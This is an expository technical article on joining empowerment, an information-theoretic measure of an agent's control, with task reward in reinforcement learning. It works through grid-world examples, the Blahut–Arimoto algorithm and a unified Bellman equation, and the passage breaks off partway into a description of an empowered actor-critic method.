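# Combining Empowerment with Task Reward in Reinforcement Learning

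## Empowerment, task reward and three ways to join them

Empowerment is a measure from information theory of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment* in 2005 as a general utility for animals and machines that have no particular goal at the moment. Their examples were money, rank in a chimpanzee group and sugar around a bacterium. More of any of these widens what the owner can do next, so one formula might cover them all. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, usually starts with a goal that a designer has fixed. Researchers have combined the two, hoping that an agent that values having options will learn its task sooner. However, finishing a task often means giving up options, so such an agent may hold back.

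### States, actions and return

Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process. At step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$ and the agent picks an action $a_t$. The world then moves to a state $s_{t+1}$, at random according to a transition distribution $p(s' \mid s, a)$, and the agent receives a reward $r_t$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

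$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

in which the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, shrinks later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of the same reward now.

*Task reward*, often called *extrinsic reward*, comes from the environment or the designer for doing the task. An *intrinsic reward*, or *bonus*, is one that the agent computes for itself. Researchers are interested in bonuses largely because some tasks give zero reward almost everywhere. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) gives the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* as an example. The player earns points only for finding an object or reaching the exit of a room, which takes a long sequence of correct moves, so an agent that starts by moving at random almost never receives a reward to learn from.

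### Control as information

The *entropy* $H(X)$ of a random variable is the uncertainty about its value before anyone observes it. For $n$ equally likely values it is $\log_2 n$ bits. *Mutual information* is the amount by which observing one variable lowers the entropy of another. For an action $A$ and the state $S'$ that follows it,

$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A) = H(A) - H(A \mid S').$$

The first form is the variety of outcomes minus the noise, which is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when the action is known. The second is the variety of actions minus the uncertainty about which action the agent took that remains after seeing where it ended up. The two are always equal, and most neural-network estimates build on the second.

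Klyubin and colleagues treat whatever lies between an action and a later observation as a communication channel. The agent sends an action and receives a state. The capacity of a channel is the highest mutual information that any choice of inputs can produce, and empowerment is the capacity of the agent's own channel from state $s$:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s).$$

Because the maximum is taken over all action distributions, empowerment depends only on the state and the environment's dynamics, not on the task or the agent's policy. For $n$-step empowerment, $A$ is a sequence of $n$ actions and $S'$ is the state after the last one.

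When the world is deterministic, the noise term vanishes and empowerment becomes the logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can reach. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv computed this in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) for a grid where the agent can step north, south, east or west or stay put, and a step into a wall leaves it in place. From an open cell the agent can reach five states in one step, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. It can reach three states from a corner and two from a dead end.

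Suppose the floor is slippery, and one time in five a slip replaces the chosen action with one picked at random from the five. In an open cell, the agent then lands where it meant to with probability 0.84 and in each of the other four places with probability 0.04. Given the action, the uncertainty about where it lands is 0.95 bits, so empowerment is 2.32 − 0.95 = 1.37 bits. The same calculation for the other cells gives the last column.

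| Cell | Distinct outcomes | Empowerment, dry floor | Empowerment, slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 5 | 2.32 bits | 1.37 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 0.91 bits |
| Dead end | 2 | 1.00 bit | 0.55 bits |

A slippery open cell has lower empowerment than a dry corner. If slipping replaced every action with a random one, the agent would still end up in five different places equally often, but its empowerment would be exactly zero because its choices would not affect where it ended up.

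The designer's choice of horizon $n$ changes empowerment a good deal. On an open grid the agent can reach 13 cells in two steps (3.70 bits) and 61 in five (5.93 bits), and a longer horizon lets walls further away affect the value. But Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment* that if the horizon is long enough for an agent in a 100-cell maze to reach every cell from every other, its empowerment is the same everywhere.

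The other choice is which parts of the state count toward empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues put a pushable box on the grid. When the agent could sense the box's position, five-step empowerment rose as high as 7.79 bits near the box, because leaving the box in different places now led to different sensor readings. Without that information, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, as if the box were not there. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes this choice in the definition as a matrix that selects the state components the agent seeks to control. The formula for empowerment is task-independent, but whoever selects those components can build in a fair amount of knowledge about the task.

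### Informative actions and well-placed states

People use "maximising empowerment" for two aims, which *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls *potential* and *effective* empowerment. Potential empowerment is the maximum defined above, the most control available from a state. Effective empowerment is the mutual information that a particular policy, or set of policies, actually produces there.

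Effective and potential empowerment can differ even on the dry grid. A policy that always steps north has zero effective empowerment in every cell, because an observer who knows the policy learns nothing from seeing the result. Yet if north leads out of a dead end onto open floor, that step raises the agent's potential empowerment from 1 bit to 2.32 bits. An agent in an open cell that picks each of its five actions equally often has the full 2.32 bits of effective empowerment, even though it is only wandering at random.

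The difference between effective and potential empowerment matters a lot for an agent with a task. A bonus for effective empowerment rewards varied behaviour wherever the outcomes are distinguishable, so it pushes the policy towards randomness. If the bonus is for potential empowerment, the agent is rewarded for being in states where that quantity is high, and the policy that gets it there can be as deterministic as the task requires.

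The confusion comes partly from the founding papers. Klyubin and colleagues wrote that one can read the capacity-achieving distribution as the actions the agent should follow to put the most information into its sensor. That is true, but it describes effective empowerment. Salge and colleagues state that this distribution differs from the one that governs an empowerment-driven agent, which only works out how it *could* affect the world. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) also uses the capacity-achieving distribution only to score a state, without claiming that anyone will act that way.

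### Computing it exactly

For a small problem with noise, the standard tool is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which finds the capacity-achieving distribution by repeated reweighting. It needs the transition probabilities from the current state. It starts with any distribution $p$ that gives every action some probability, usually the uniform one, since an action that starts at zero stays at zero. Then, for each action $a$, it computes a score

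$$d_a = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\log \frac{p(s' \mid s, a)}{\sum_{b} p(b)\,p(s' \mid s, b)},$$

which is large when the results of $a$ look unlike the average result. It multiplies each $p(a)$ by $e^{d_a}$, rescales so that the probabilities sum to one, and computes the scores again. The sum of $p(a)\,d_a$ is the current estimate of empowerment, and the loop ends when that estimate stops moving.

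The dead end on the dry floor is a convenient test. One of the five actions leaves the cell, and the other four (staying, or bumping into one of three walls) do not. Under the uniform start the agent leaves with probability 0.2, so the score of the leaving action is $\log 5$ and that of each other action is $\log 1.25$. The first estimate is 0.72 bits. Multiplying the action probabilities by 5 and 1.25 respectively and rescaling gives the leaving action a probability of one half and each of the four equivalent actions one eighth. Both outcomes are now equally likely and every score is the same, so the estimate reaches the correct value of 1 bit after one round.

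Empowerment is hard to calculate because there are so many possible action sequences. With five actions and a ten-step horizon there are about 9.8 million, and the calculation must be repeated in each state. It also requires an accurate model of the world, which an agent does not have when it starts learning.

### Estimating it in large problems

Several methods get around this, each with its own bias. For deterministic worlds, *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) samples some of the action sequences and counts the distinct end states. Sampling can only miss states, so the estimate approaches the true value from below, and does so slowly when a few end states are hard to reach at random. For continuous systems, one can approximate the dynamics near a state by a linear channel with Gaussian noise. The capacity can then be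 found by water-filling, which spreads a limited amount of action power across the directions in which actions have the most effect.

Neural-network methods mostly use a lower bound. Take the second form of mutual information, $H(A) - H(A \mid S')$. The hard part is the true probability of each action given the outcome, so one trains a network $q(a \mid s, s')$ to guess it, an inverse dynamics model. Then

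$$I(A;S' \mid s) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(a \mid s, s') - \log p(a \mid s)\big],$$

with equality when the network's guesses match the true probabilities. A poor network therefore understates control in expectation. Early in training, that is a real weakness for a bonus, since a low value may mean that the agent is stuck or only that the network is still bad.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (October 2026) is the current example of moving from single actions to *skills*. A skill is a policy that takes an extra input vector $z$ and behaves differently for different vectors. Ji and colleagues draw $z$ at random, run the skill, and train a classifier to recognise $z$ from the starting state and a later one. The skill policy earns reward when the classifier can recognise $z$. The classifier can tell many skills apart when they start from a state where the agent can do many clearly different things,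 and the average value of the skills started from a state is a lower bound on that state's potential empowerment. A second policy receives that average (over eight random skills, in practice) as its reward and learns to reach states that score highly. In each episode of data collection, the second policy runs for 100 steps, and then a skill takes over from the state it has reached.

Because skills react to what happens along the way, this is *closed-loop* empowerment. The 2005 definition was open-loop, with the whole action sequence fixed beforehand. Closed-loop capacity is never smaller than open-loop capacity, since fixed sequences are among the policies it maximises over. In 2013 Salge and colleagues guessed that the difference would be slight in most scenarios, but that looks doubtful for a robot that has to keep its balance.

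Ji and colleagues ran their method with no task reward. A simulated four-legged robot walked to the middle of its arena and stayed there, and its skills led in different directions from that point. When only the position of a ball counted towards empowerment, the robot went to the ball and used its skills to kick it in different directions. In Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the survival game Crafter, the agent reached 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode after a billion steps, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier result from intrinsic exploration. It gathered wood, made tools and, early in training, built shelters against enemies at night.

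The Crafter result should be discounted somewhat. The step count leaves out the extra simulated steps used to train the classifier, 0.9 for every step counted. The classifier also saw only the agent's inventory. Ji and colleagues chose this so that the agent would not gain from precise control over its own hunger or health, which is sensible, but it also steers the agent toward gathering and crafting. One of their ablations also fits poorly with the theory. The reward that keeps the score a true lower bound on empowerment discourages exploration, so they phase in the bounding term during training. Leaving it out gave the most achievements, more than nine, while using it throughout gave far fewer. Some of the agent's success therefore seems to have come from the exploratory reward at the start rather than from seeking control.

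The comparisons with older empowerment methods are even weaker, because neither of the two methods had complete public code and Ji and colleagues had to rebuild both. Still, the comparisons are reasonable evidence that estimates of potential empowerment can now produce recognisable behaviour outside toy environments.

### Joining the two signals

The most common way to join empowerment to a task is to add it. The agent learns from

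$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{task}} + \beta\, \mathcal{E}(s),$$

where $\alpha$ multiplies the task reward and $\beta$, the bonus weight, multiplies empowerment. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the general version for any intrinsic reward with weights that sum to one. This loses nothing, because only the ratio of the weights affects which policy is best. Choosing the ratio is the hard part. Task reward comes in whatever units the designer picked and empowerment in bits, and no exchange rate exists in advance. Within this family some methods build both terms into one Bellman equation, the recursive equation for the value of a state, and some shrink $\beta$ to zero as training goes on.

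A second approach sets a constraint. The agent maximises empowerment among policies whose task return is at least some level $c$, or maximises task return among policies that keep a minimum of empowerment. The designer has to choose an acceptable level of performance, which is often easier than choosing a weight between reward and bits of empowerment. An algorithm can adjust that weight automatically until the constraint holds.

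An agent can also use the two signals one after the other. It first learns from empowerment alone, then learns the task from task reward alone, starting from the policy, skills or model it acquired in the first phase. The final objective then contains nothing that conflicts with the task. However, the first phase requires experience of its own, so a claim that such an agent learns faster means little unless the comparison includes those steps.

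The original argument for empowerment is that it prepares an agent for goals it has not yet received. In a 10 × 10 maze, Klyubin and colleagues found that cells with high ten-step empowerment tend to be close, on average, to all the other cells, so an agent that waits there is well placed to reach a new goal. Salge and colleagues caution that the relation can fail, for instance when the one interesting object in the world lies beyond the horizon. An agent that is dead, toppled or wedged in a corner has little or no empowerment, so the bonus should also teach it to avoid those states long before it sees any task reward. Yu and colleagues note that skills can also carry over to new tasks.

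Salge and colleagues say that empowerment is designed to identify good states once the agent knows the local dynamics, not to drive exploration. An agent in a highly empowered state has no reason to leave it for somewhere new. Empowerment can even discourage exploration. As Salge and colleagues note in their 2014 paper, a region that the agent has not yet modelled well may look noisy, and noise lowers estimated empowerment, so the agent avoids a place it should investigate. Curiosity bonuses, which reward surprise or novelty, tend to draw the agent toward such regions.

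The conflict with the task follows from the definition of empowerment. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out a goal state that is not highly empowered. On the dry grid, empowerment is 1 bit at a goal at the bottom of a dead end and 2.32 bits on the open floor outside. Klyubin and colleagues summed up their principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open", but with a task reward, not everything else is equal. Whether the agent enters the dead end depends on $\beta$, the discount factor and whether reaching the goal ends the episode, because the agent receives the empowerment bonus at every step but may receive the goal reward only once.

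## One Bellman equation for reward and empowerment

An agent that collects both task reward and an empowerment bonus has to trade one against the other at every step, and each choice also changes how much of both it can collect later. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, put this trade-off into a single recursive equation and proved that it has exactly one solution. They hypothesized that empowerment would guide an agent early in training, while its policy is still poor, and tested this on simulated robots. The combination is somewhat odd because, as a reviewer remarked in the paper's 2019 NeurIPS reviews, researchers invented empowerment to do without external rewards.

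The theory extends Bellman's equation for ordinary reinforcement learning,

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big( R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^*(s')\big] \Big).$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the value of state $s$, the highest expected return any policy can get from there. It equals the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the next state. Value iteration solves the equation by starting with any guess for $V$, computing the right-hand side for every state, and repeating with the result as the next guess.

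### The joint objective

Leibfried and colleagues look for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\left(\alpha R(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log\frac{p_\pi(a_t\mid s_t,s_{t+1})}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}\right)\right].$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are zero or positive. In the logarithm, $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the action beforehand. The numerator is the true inverse dynamics model, the probability of the same action given where the agent ended up. Bayes' rule gives it as

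$$p_\pi(a\mid s,s') = \frac{p(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_b p(s'\mid s,b)\,\pi(b\mid s)}.$$

The logarithm is positive when the outcome makes the action taken more probable, zero when it leaves that probability unchanged, and negative when it lowers it. Suppose an agent in an open cell on the slippery floor picks each of its five actions equally often. If it lands where it meant to, the probability of the action it took rises from 0.2 to 0.84, and the logarithm is +2.07 bits. If it slips into another cell, the probability falls to 0.04, and the logarithm is −2.32 bits. The agent lands where it meant to 84% of the time, so the average is 1.37 bits, which equals the cell's empowerment.

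The bonus is therefore effective empowerment over one step, and its discounted sum along the path is cumulative empowerment. Leibfried and colleagues use single actions rather than action sequences so that the agent does not need a separate multi-step policy. They argue that summing over time still gives high values to states with many reachable futures.

### Why this is not an ordinary decision problem

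In an ordinary Markov decision process, the designer fixes the reward for each action in each state before learning begins. With the empowerment term, the reward also depends on the policy. On the dry floor, a step north from an open cell earns a bonus of 2.32 bits if the agent picks its five actions equally often, and no bonus if it always steps north. The usual method of finding the best action and always taking it fails because it removes that action's bonus.

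Methods that reward random behaviour already handle the policy in the denominator well. The inverse model is harder to handle because it also depends on the policy, and finding the best policy requires the inverse model.

Leibfried and colleagues get around this by replacing $p_\pi$ with a free distribution $q(a \mid s,s')$ and maximising over $q$ as well as $\pi$. This does not change the problem, because the bound behind the neural estimates of empowerment applies here too, and the best $q$ is $p_\pi$ itself. The value equation becomes

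$$V^*(s) = \max_{\pi,\,q}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\alpha R(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\beta\log\frac{q(a\mid s,s')}{\pi(a\mid s)} + \gamma V^*(s')\right]\right].$$

### Solving for the policy

Suppose for a moment that $q$ does not change. Collect everything that does not involve $\pi$ into one score per action,

$$U(s,a) = \alpha R(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\beta \log q(a\mid s,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\big].$$

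The agent then has to maximise $\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,[\,U(s,a) - \beta\log\pi(a\mid s)\,]$ over probabilities that sum to one. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ takes care of the constraint. Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives

$$U(s,a) - \beta\log\pi(a\mid s) - \beta - \lambda = 0,$$

so $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ equals $U(s,a)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for all actions. Rescaling gives the optimal policy,

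$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(U(s,a)/\beta\big)}{\sum_b \exp\big(U(s,b)/\beta\big)}.$$

Substituting this back makes $U(s,a) - \beta\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$ equal for every action, and that common number is the value of the state:

$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \exp\big(U(s,a)/\beta\big).$$

This *log-sum-exp* is a smooth version of the maximum. For two actions with scores 1 and 0, it gives 1.31 at $\beta = 1$ and almost exactly 1 at $\beta = 0.1$. The logarithms are natural, so information is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

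Neither formula can be evaluated directly, because $U$ contains the best $q$, which depends on $\pi^*$. An agent can use them only by iterating.

### Blahut–Arimoto inside, value iteration outside

The algorithm has two levels, and it needs the transition probabilities for both. The outer level is value iteration. It starts with $V = 0$ in every state and repeatedly replaces $V$ with the log-sum-exp of the scores. Before each replacement, the inner level has to find the right $q$ for the current $V$. In each state it starts from any policy that gives every action some probability, and then alternates between two steps:

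1. Compute $q$ from the current policy by Bayes' rule.
2. Compute the policy from the current $q$ by the exponential formula.

It stops when $q$ and $\pi$ no longer change by more than a small threshold.

The inner level is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm with task reward and future value added. The plain version, which *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) sets out for empowerment, multiplies the probability of action $a$ in every round by $e^{d_a}$, where $d_a$ is the score for distinctive results. Inserting Bayes' rule into the exponential formula shows that the combined version multiplies it by

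$$\exp\left(d_a + \frac{\alpha R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]}{\beta}\right)$$

and then rescales. An action gains probability if its results are distinctive, if it pays well or if it leads somewhere valuable.

For example, suppose a state has three actions. Action 1 leads to $x$ and earns a reward of 1, while actions 2 and 3 both lead to $y$ and earn nothing. We assume $\alpha = \beta = 1$, ignore the future, and start with equal probabilities for the three actions. An observer who sees $x$ knows that the agent took action 1, so $q(1\mid x) = 1$. An observer who sees $y$ cannot tell actions 2 and 3 apart, so each gets $q = 1/2$. The exponential formula gives action 1 a weight of $e^{1} = e$ and each of the others a weight of $e^{\log(1/2)} = 1/2$. The weights add up to $e + 1$, so the agent takes action 1 with probability $e/(e+1)$, or about 0.73, and each of the others with probability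 about 0.13. A second round gives the same probabilities.

If the starting policy had favoured action 2 over action 3 by three to one, the final policy would too. The agent would still take action 1 with probability 0.73, and the value would still be $\log(e+1) = 1.31$. More than one policy can therefore be optimal, but all optimal policies have the same value.

Noise can make the inner loop take more rounds. Suppose no action earns a reward, action 1 leads to $x$, action 2 leads to $y$, and action 3 leads to $x$ or $y$ with equal probability. The outcome doesn't help an observer tell whether the agent took action 3, and each round halves that action's probability relative to actions 1 and 2. In the limit the agent never takes it.

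### Redundant actions and entropy regularisation

*Entropy regularisation* is the established way to keep a policy random. It adds $-\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)$ to the reward, which on average is $\beta$ times the entropy of the policy, and it gives an exponential formula for the policy without the $q$ term. In the three-action state the weights are $e$, 1 and 1, so the agent takes action 1 with probability $e/(e+2) = 0.58$.

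| | Joint objective | Entropy regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 (to $x$, reward 1) | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Action 2 (to $y$, reward 0) | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Action 3 (to $y$, reward 0) | 0.13 | 0.21 |

The agent with the entropy bonus gets less reward because the bonus encourages it to mix actions 2 and 3, although mixing them has no effect on the world. That mixing accounts for 0.29 of its 0.98 nats of entropy. With $n$ copies of the action that leads to $y$, the entropy rule gives action 1 a probability of $e/(e+n)$, while the joint objective still gives it 0.73. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes empowerment as maximising the entropy of actions while keeping them reliably tied to what the agent then observes. Entropy regularisation keeps only the first of the two terms in $H(A) - H(A \mid S')$.

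The two rules coincide when every action has its own deterministic outcome. The outcome then identifies the action with certainty, so $p_\pi(a \mid s,s') = 1$ and the bonus $\log(p_\pi/\pi)$ becomes $-\log\pi$, which is the entropy bonus. If several actions share an outcome in a deterministic world, the joint objective behaves like entropy regularisation over outcomes instead of actions:

$$V^*(s) = \beta\log\sum_{s'}\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big[\max_{a \to s'}\alpha R(s,a) + \gamma V^*(s')\Big]\right).$$

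The sum runs over the distinct next states, and the maximum picks the best-paid action that leads to each.

Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, reached the same bonus by starting from entropy regularisation and asking how to make an agent's next states varied rather than its actions. The entropy of the next state is the sum of the environment's noise and the mutual information between action and next state. They dropped the noise, which an agent trying to control something should not seek, and kept the mutual information, which gives the bonus $\log(q/\pi)$. They also proved that this bonus equals the entropy bonus when all actions have distinct deterministic outcomes.

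Their test used a map of four rooms, with the agent starting in the bottom right corner and the goal in the top left. The agent earned 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and an episode ended at the goal or after 100 steps. Its actions were up, left, down and $n$ copies of right. At $n = 35$, an agent that picks its 38 actions equally often moves right 92% of the time. As $n$ grew, soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm with an entropy bonus, stayed close to where it started and stopped reaching the goal. The agent with the mutual-information bonus still reached it. Baram and colleagues built this environment to bring out the problem, so it shows how bad redundancy can get but doesn't measure how common it is. The result is still a clear example of the empowerment term helping an agent find a rare reward.

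### What the proofs establish

Leibfried and colleagues prove in three steps that the value equation has exactly one solution. First, for a fixed $q$ and $\pi$, the bonus is a fixed number per state, so standard theory gives a unique value. Second, for a given $V$, the Blahut–Arimoto loop finds the best $q$ and $\pi$ in one state. Third, the values of the best pair solve the equation, and no other values do.

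The proofs assume bounded rewards, finitely many states and actions, $\gamma < 1$, and an inner loop that starts from a policy giving every action nonzero probability.

Leibfried and colleagues state, as an intermediate claim, that any fixed pair $(q,\pi)$ has a finite value as long as rewards are bounded. This needs a small repair, because the logarithm is minus infinity if $q$ gives zero probability to an action that $\pi$ takes. The main result still holds, because such a $q$ never attains the maximum. One can also leave $q$ out of the argument, since with the optimal $q$ the bonus is a mutual information, which lies between 0 and $\log|\mathcal{A}|$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions.

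Value iteration converges geometrically. Take two guesses for $V$ that differ by at most $D$ in any state. For any policy, the reward and the bonus are the same under both guesses, so only the discounted future value differs, by at most $\gamma D$. The same limit holds for the best policies, so each sweep shrinks the error by a factor of at least $\gamma$. Starting from $V = 0$, the error after $i$ sweeps is at most

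$$\gamma^i\,\frac{\alpha\max|R| + \beta\log|\mathcal{A}|}{1-\gamma}.$$

With nine actions, $\gamma = 0.95$, $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, the bound guarantees an error below 0.0005 after 222 sweeps. This assumes the inner loop fully converges in each sweep. If it leaves an error of up to $\delta$ per sweep, the final values can be off by as much as $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $20\delta$ at this discount.

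The guarantee is weaker for the inner loop. After $M$ rounds from a uniform start, the remaining shortfall is at most $\beta\log|\mathcal{A}|/M$. In practice it can be far smaller. In the example with the random third action, the shortfall after ten rounds is less than 0.001 nats, while the bound allows 0.11. For plain channel capacity, *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm* (Fasoulakis, 2024) proves that the error falls exponentially until it reaches a chosen tolerance, for any sufficiently small constant tolerance. The theorem does not cover the extra reward term, but the similarity of the two problems suggests that the $O(1/M)$ rate is pessimistic.

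The total computation grows with the number of sweeps, inner rounds and actions, and with the square of the number of states. This is a lot for a large problem, but the number of actions is not raised to the power of the horizon, as it is in $n$-step empowerment.

The NeurIPS reviewers had few complaints about the mathematics. One called the theory sound, another checked parts of the proofs and found no significant flaw, and the third was surprised that nobody had shown the result before. But the result is about the combined objective, and none of the theorems covers how much task reward the agent gives up for empowerment, or how many steps it needs when it has to learn the dynamics from experience.

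### Special cases

By changing the weights or restricting $q$, Leibfried and colleagues recover several existing methods.

| Change to the joint equation | Result |
|---|---|
| $\alpha = 1$, $\beta \to 0$ | Ordinary value iteration |
| $\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 1$ | Cumulative one-step empowerment, or plain one-step empowerment if also $\gamma \to 0$ |
| $q$ is a fixed reference policy $q(a \mid s)$ | A penalty for departing from that policy |
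| $q$ is fixed and uniform | Entropy regularisation, as in soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic |
| $q(a)$ is the same in every state, and the agent optimises it | Mutual-information regularisation |
| $q$ depends on the previous state and action | A formulation based on directed information |

In the first row, the log-sum-exp becomes an ordinary maximum as $\beta$ approaches 0. With a uniform $q$, the value equation matches the soft Q-learning update, apart from a constant of $\beta\log|\mathcal{A}|$ per step. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) writes that update as a log-sum-exp of action values.

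Mutual-information regularisation works in nearly the opposite direction to empowerment, despite sounding similar. *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (Leibfried and Grau-Moya, 2019) penalises information between the *current* state and the action, which discourages the agent from tailoring its behaviour to the state. The best $q(a)$ is the agent's average action distribution over all states. The average of $\log q(a)/\pi(a\mid s)$ is never positive, whereas in the empowerment version the average at the best $q$ is never negative.

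Mutual-information regularisation is also harder to analyse. The average action distribution depends on the policy in every state, so an algorithm cannot update the states one at a time. Leibfried and Grau-Moya note that the usual proofs of uniqueness and convergence therefore do not carry over directly, although value iteration did converge in grid worlds. In the joint equation, $q$ depends on $s$, so each state's maximisation is separate and the usual proofs work.

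Leibfried and colleagues connect the last row to Tiomkin and Tishby's *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017), which combined task value and *directed information* in one recursion. Directed information measures the flow of information between an agent and its environment over time. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) restates Leibfried and colleagues' 2019 equation and uses it as a template for a similar equation for plasticity, without the task reward. Plasticity is roughly how strongly an agent's observations influence what it does.

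### The grid worlds and what cumulative empowerment counts

Leibfried and colleagues ran the two-level algorithm on a 16 × 16 grid. The agent could move to any of the eight neighbouring cells or stay put, every move succeeded, and the goal in the lower left gave a reward of +2. They used $\gamma = 0.95$ and computed the optimal values for a series of settings, with $\alpha$ rising from 0 to 1 as $\beta$ fell from 1 to 0.

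With empowerment alone, the upper right of the map had the highest values, and cells near corners and dead ends had the lowest. With reward alone, a cell's value depended on its distance from the goal. In this grid, the empowerment bonus can reach $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ nats at every step, more than the reward at the goal.

In a second grid, the agent reached its intended cell only 20% of the time, and otherwise a horizontal, vertical or diagonal disturbance shifted it by a step. Each step gave a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gave +1 and ended the episode. Leibfried and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.6$, so the next few steps mattered most. Empowerment alone now gave high values to the middle of each of two rooms and to the door between them, and low values to walls, corners, a dead end and the goal. The goal's value was low because the agent has no further influence once the episode ends.

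A NeurIPS reviewer found the grid example "not very illuminating", which is a bit harsh but understandable. The plots confirm that the algorithm runs and that changing the weights moves the values in the expected direction. They show the value of each cell, but not how often an agent reaches the goal or how quickly it learns to. The algorithm is also given the dynamics, so it has nothing to learn.

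Leibfried and colleagues take the empowerment-only maps as evidence that cumulative one-step empowerment keeps the original idea of empowerment. Another reviewer asked how much one loses by considering only single steps. The answer is fairly clear in a deterministic world without discounting, where the best one-step empowerment summed over $n$ steps is the logarithm of the number of distinct paths through the states, while $n$-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. On the open grid with five actions, there are 25 two-step paths (4.64 bits) but only 13 end states (3.70 bits).

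Cumulative one-step empowerment and ten-step empowerment can rank the same two agents in opposite orders. Suppose one agent can only switch between two cells or stay where it is. It has 1 bit of control at every step forever, so at $\gamma = 0.95$ its cumulative empowerment is 20 bits. Another agent makes ten left-or-right choices that lead to 1,024 separate rooms, and it can never leave the room it reaches. Its cumulative empowerment is only about 8 bits. But ten-step empowerment is 1 bit for the first agent and 10 bits for the second. Cumulative one-step empowerment measures lasting control, which an agent can have even if it can reach few states. In the grids of Leibfried and colleagues, the two measures probably agree on most cells, because walls and dead ends reduce both.

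### Learning empowerment first

Leibfried and colleagues also propose a second way of using the equation. The agent first solves it with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, which yields a policy $\pi_e$ that cares only about cumulative empowerment. It then computes how much information $\pi_e$ produces in each state,

$$b(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_e,\,s'}\left[\log\frac{p_{\pi_e}(a\mid s,s')}{\pi_e(a\mid s)}\right],$$

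and learns the task with the reward $\alpha R(s,a) + \beta\, b(s)$.

The bonus $b(s)$ no longer changes with the policy the agent is learning, so the second stage is an ordinary Markov decision process with a deterministic optimal policy. In the three-action state, all three actions receive the same bonus, so the agent takes action 1 every time instead of 73% of the time. A fixed state bonus influences the agent only through the states its actions lead to. The joint objective also takes those states into account, since it sums empowerment over the future, but it additionally rewards the agent for varying its actions in its current state.

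The fixed bonus differs slightly from potential empowerment because the policy $\pi_e$ maximises the discounted sum, so it may accept less information now to reach a better state. For example, potential empowerment is 1 bit in the dead end on the dry floor. If the dead end opens onto a floor so large that walls elsewhere do not matter, and $\gamma = 0.95$, then $\pi_e$ leaves it with probability 0.79 rather than one half, and $b(s)$ is about 0.75 bits. The bonus therefore makes dead ends look somewhat worse than one-step potential empowerment does.

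With constant weights, neither approach is guaranteed to find the best policy for the task. Under the joint objective, the agent keeps choosing worse actions some of the time. In the three-action state, increasing $\alpha/\beta$ from 1 to 5 raises the probability of action 1 from 0.73 to 0.993, but no finite ratio raises it to 1. Under the fixed bonus, the agent can act deterministically and still go to the wrong place if the task's rewards are in states where it has little control. Leibfried and colleagues identify schedules that shift the balance between reward and empowerment during training as the most promising direction for further work.

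## Tests of the combined equation on simulated robots

The two-level algorithm needs the transition probabilities from every state and a sum over every action. A simulated robot has no finite list of states or actions, because its controller sets motor torques that can take any value within a range, and the robot starts without a model of its dynamics. Leibfried and colleagues so replaced the exact calculations with neural networks. They built one algorithm for each of their two ways of using the equation. *Empowered actor-critic* (EAC) learns the task and empowerment together. *Actor-critic with intrinsic empowerment* (ACIE) adds a learned empowerment bonus to the reward of another algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC).

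### Empowered actor-critic

An actor-critic method trains a policy network (the actor) alongside value networks (the critics) that estimate the return the actor will collect. EAC stores every transition $(s, a, r, s')$ in a *replay buffer*. After each step in the environment, it draws 256 stored transitions at random and updates each network once.

| Network | Input | Output | Also in SAC? |
|---|---|---|---|
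| Policy $\pi$ | $s$ | Distribution over actions | Yes |
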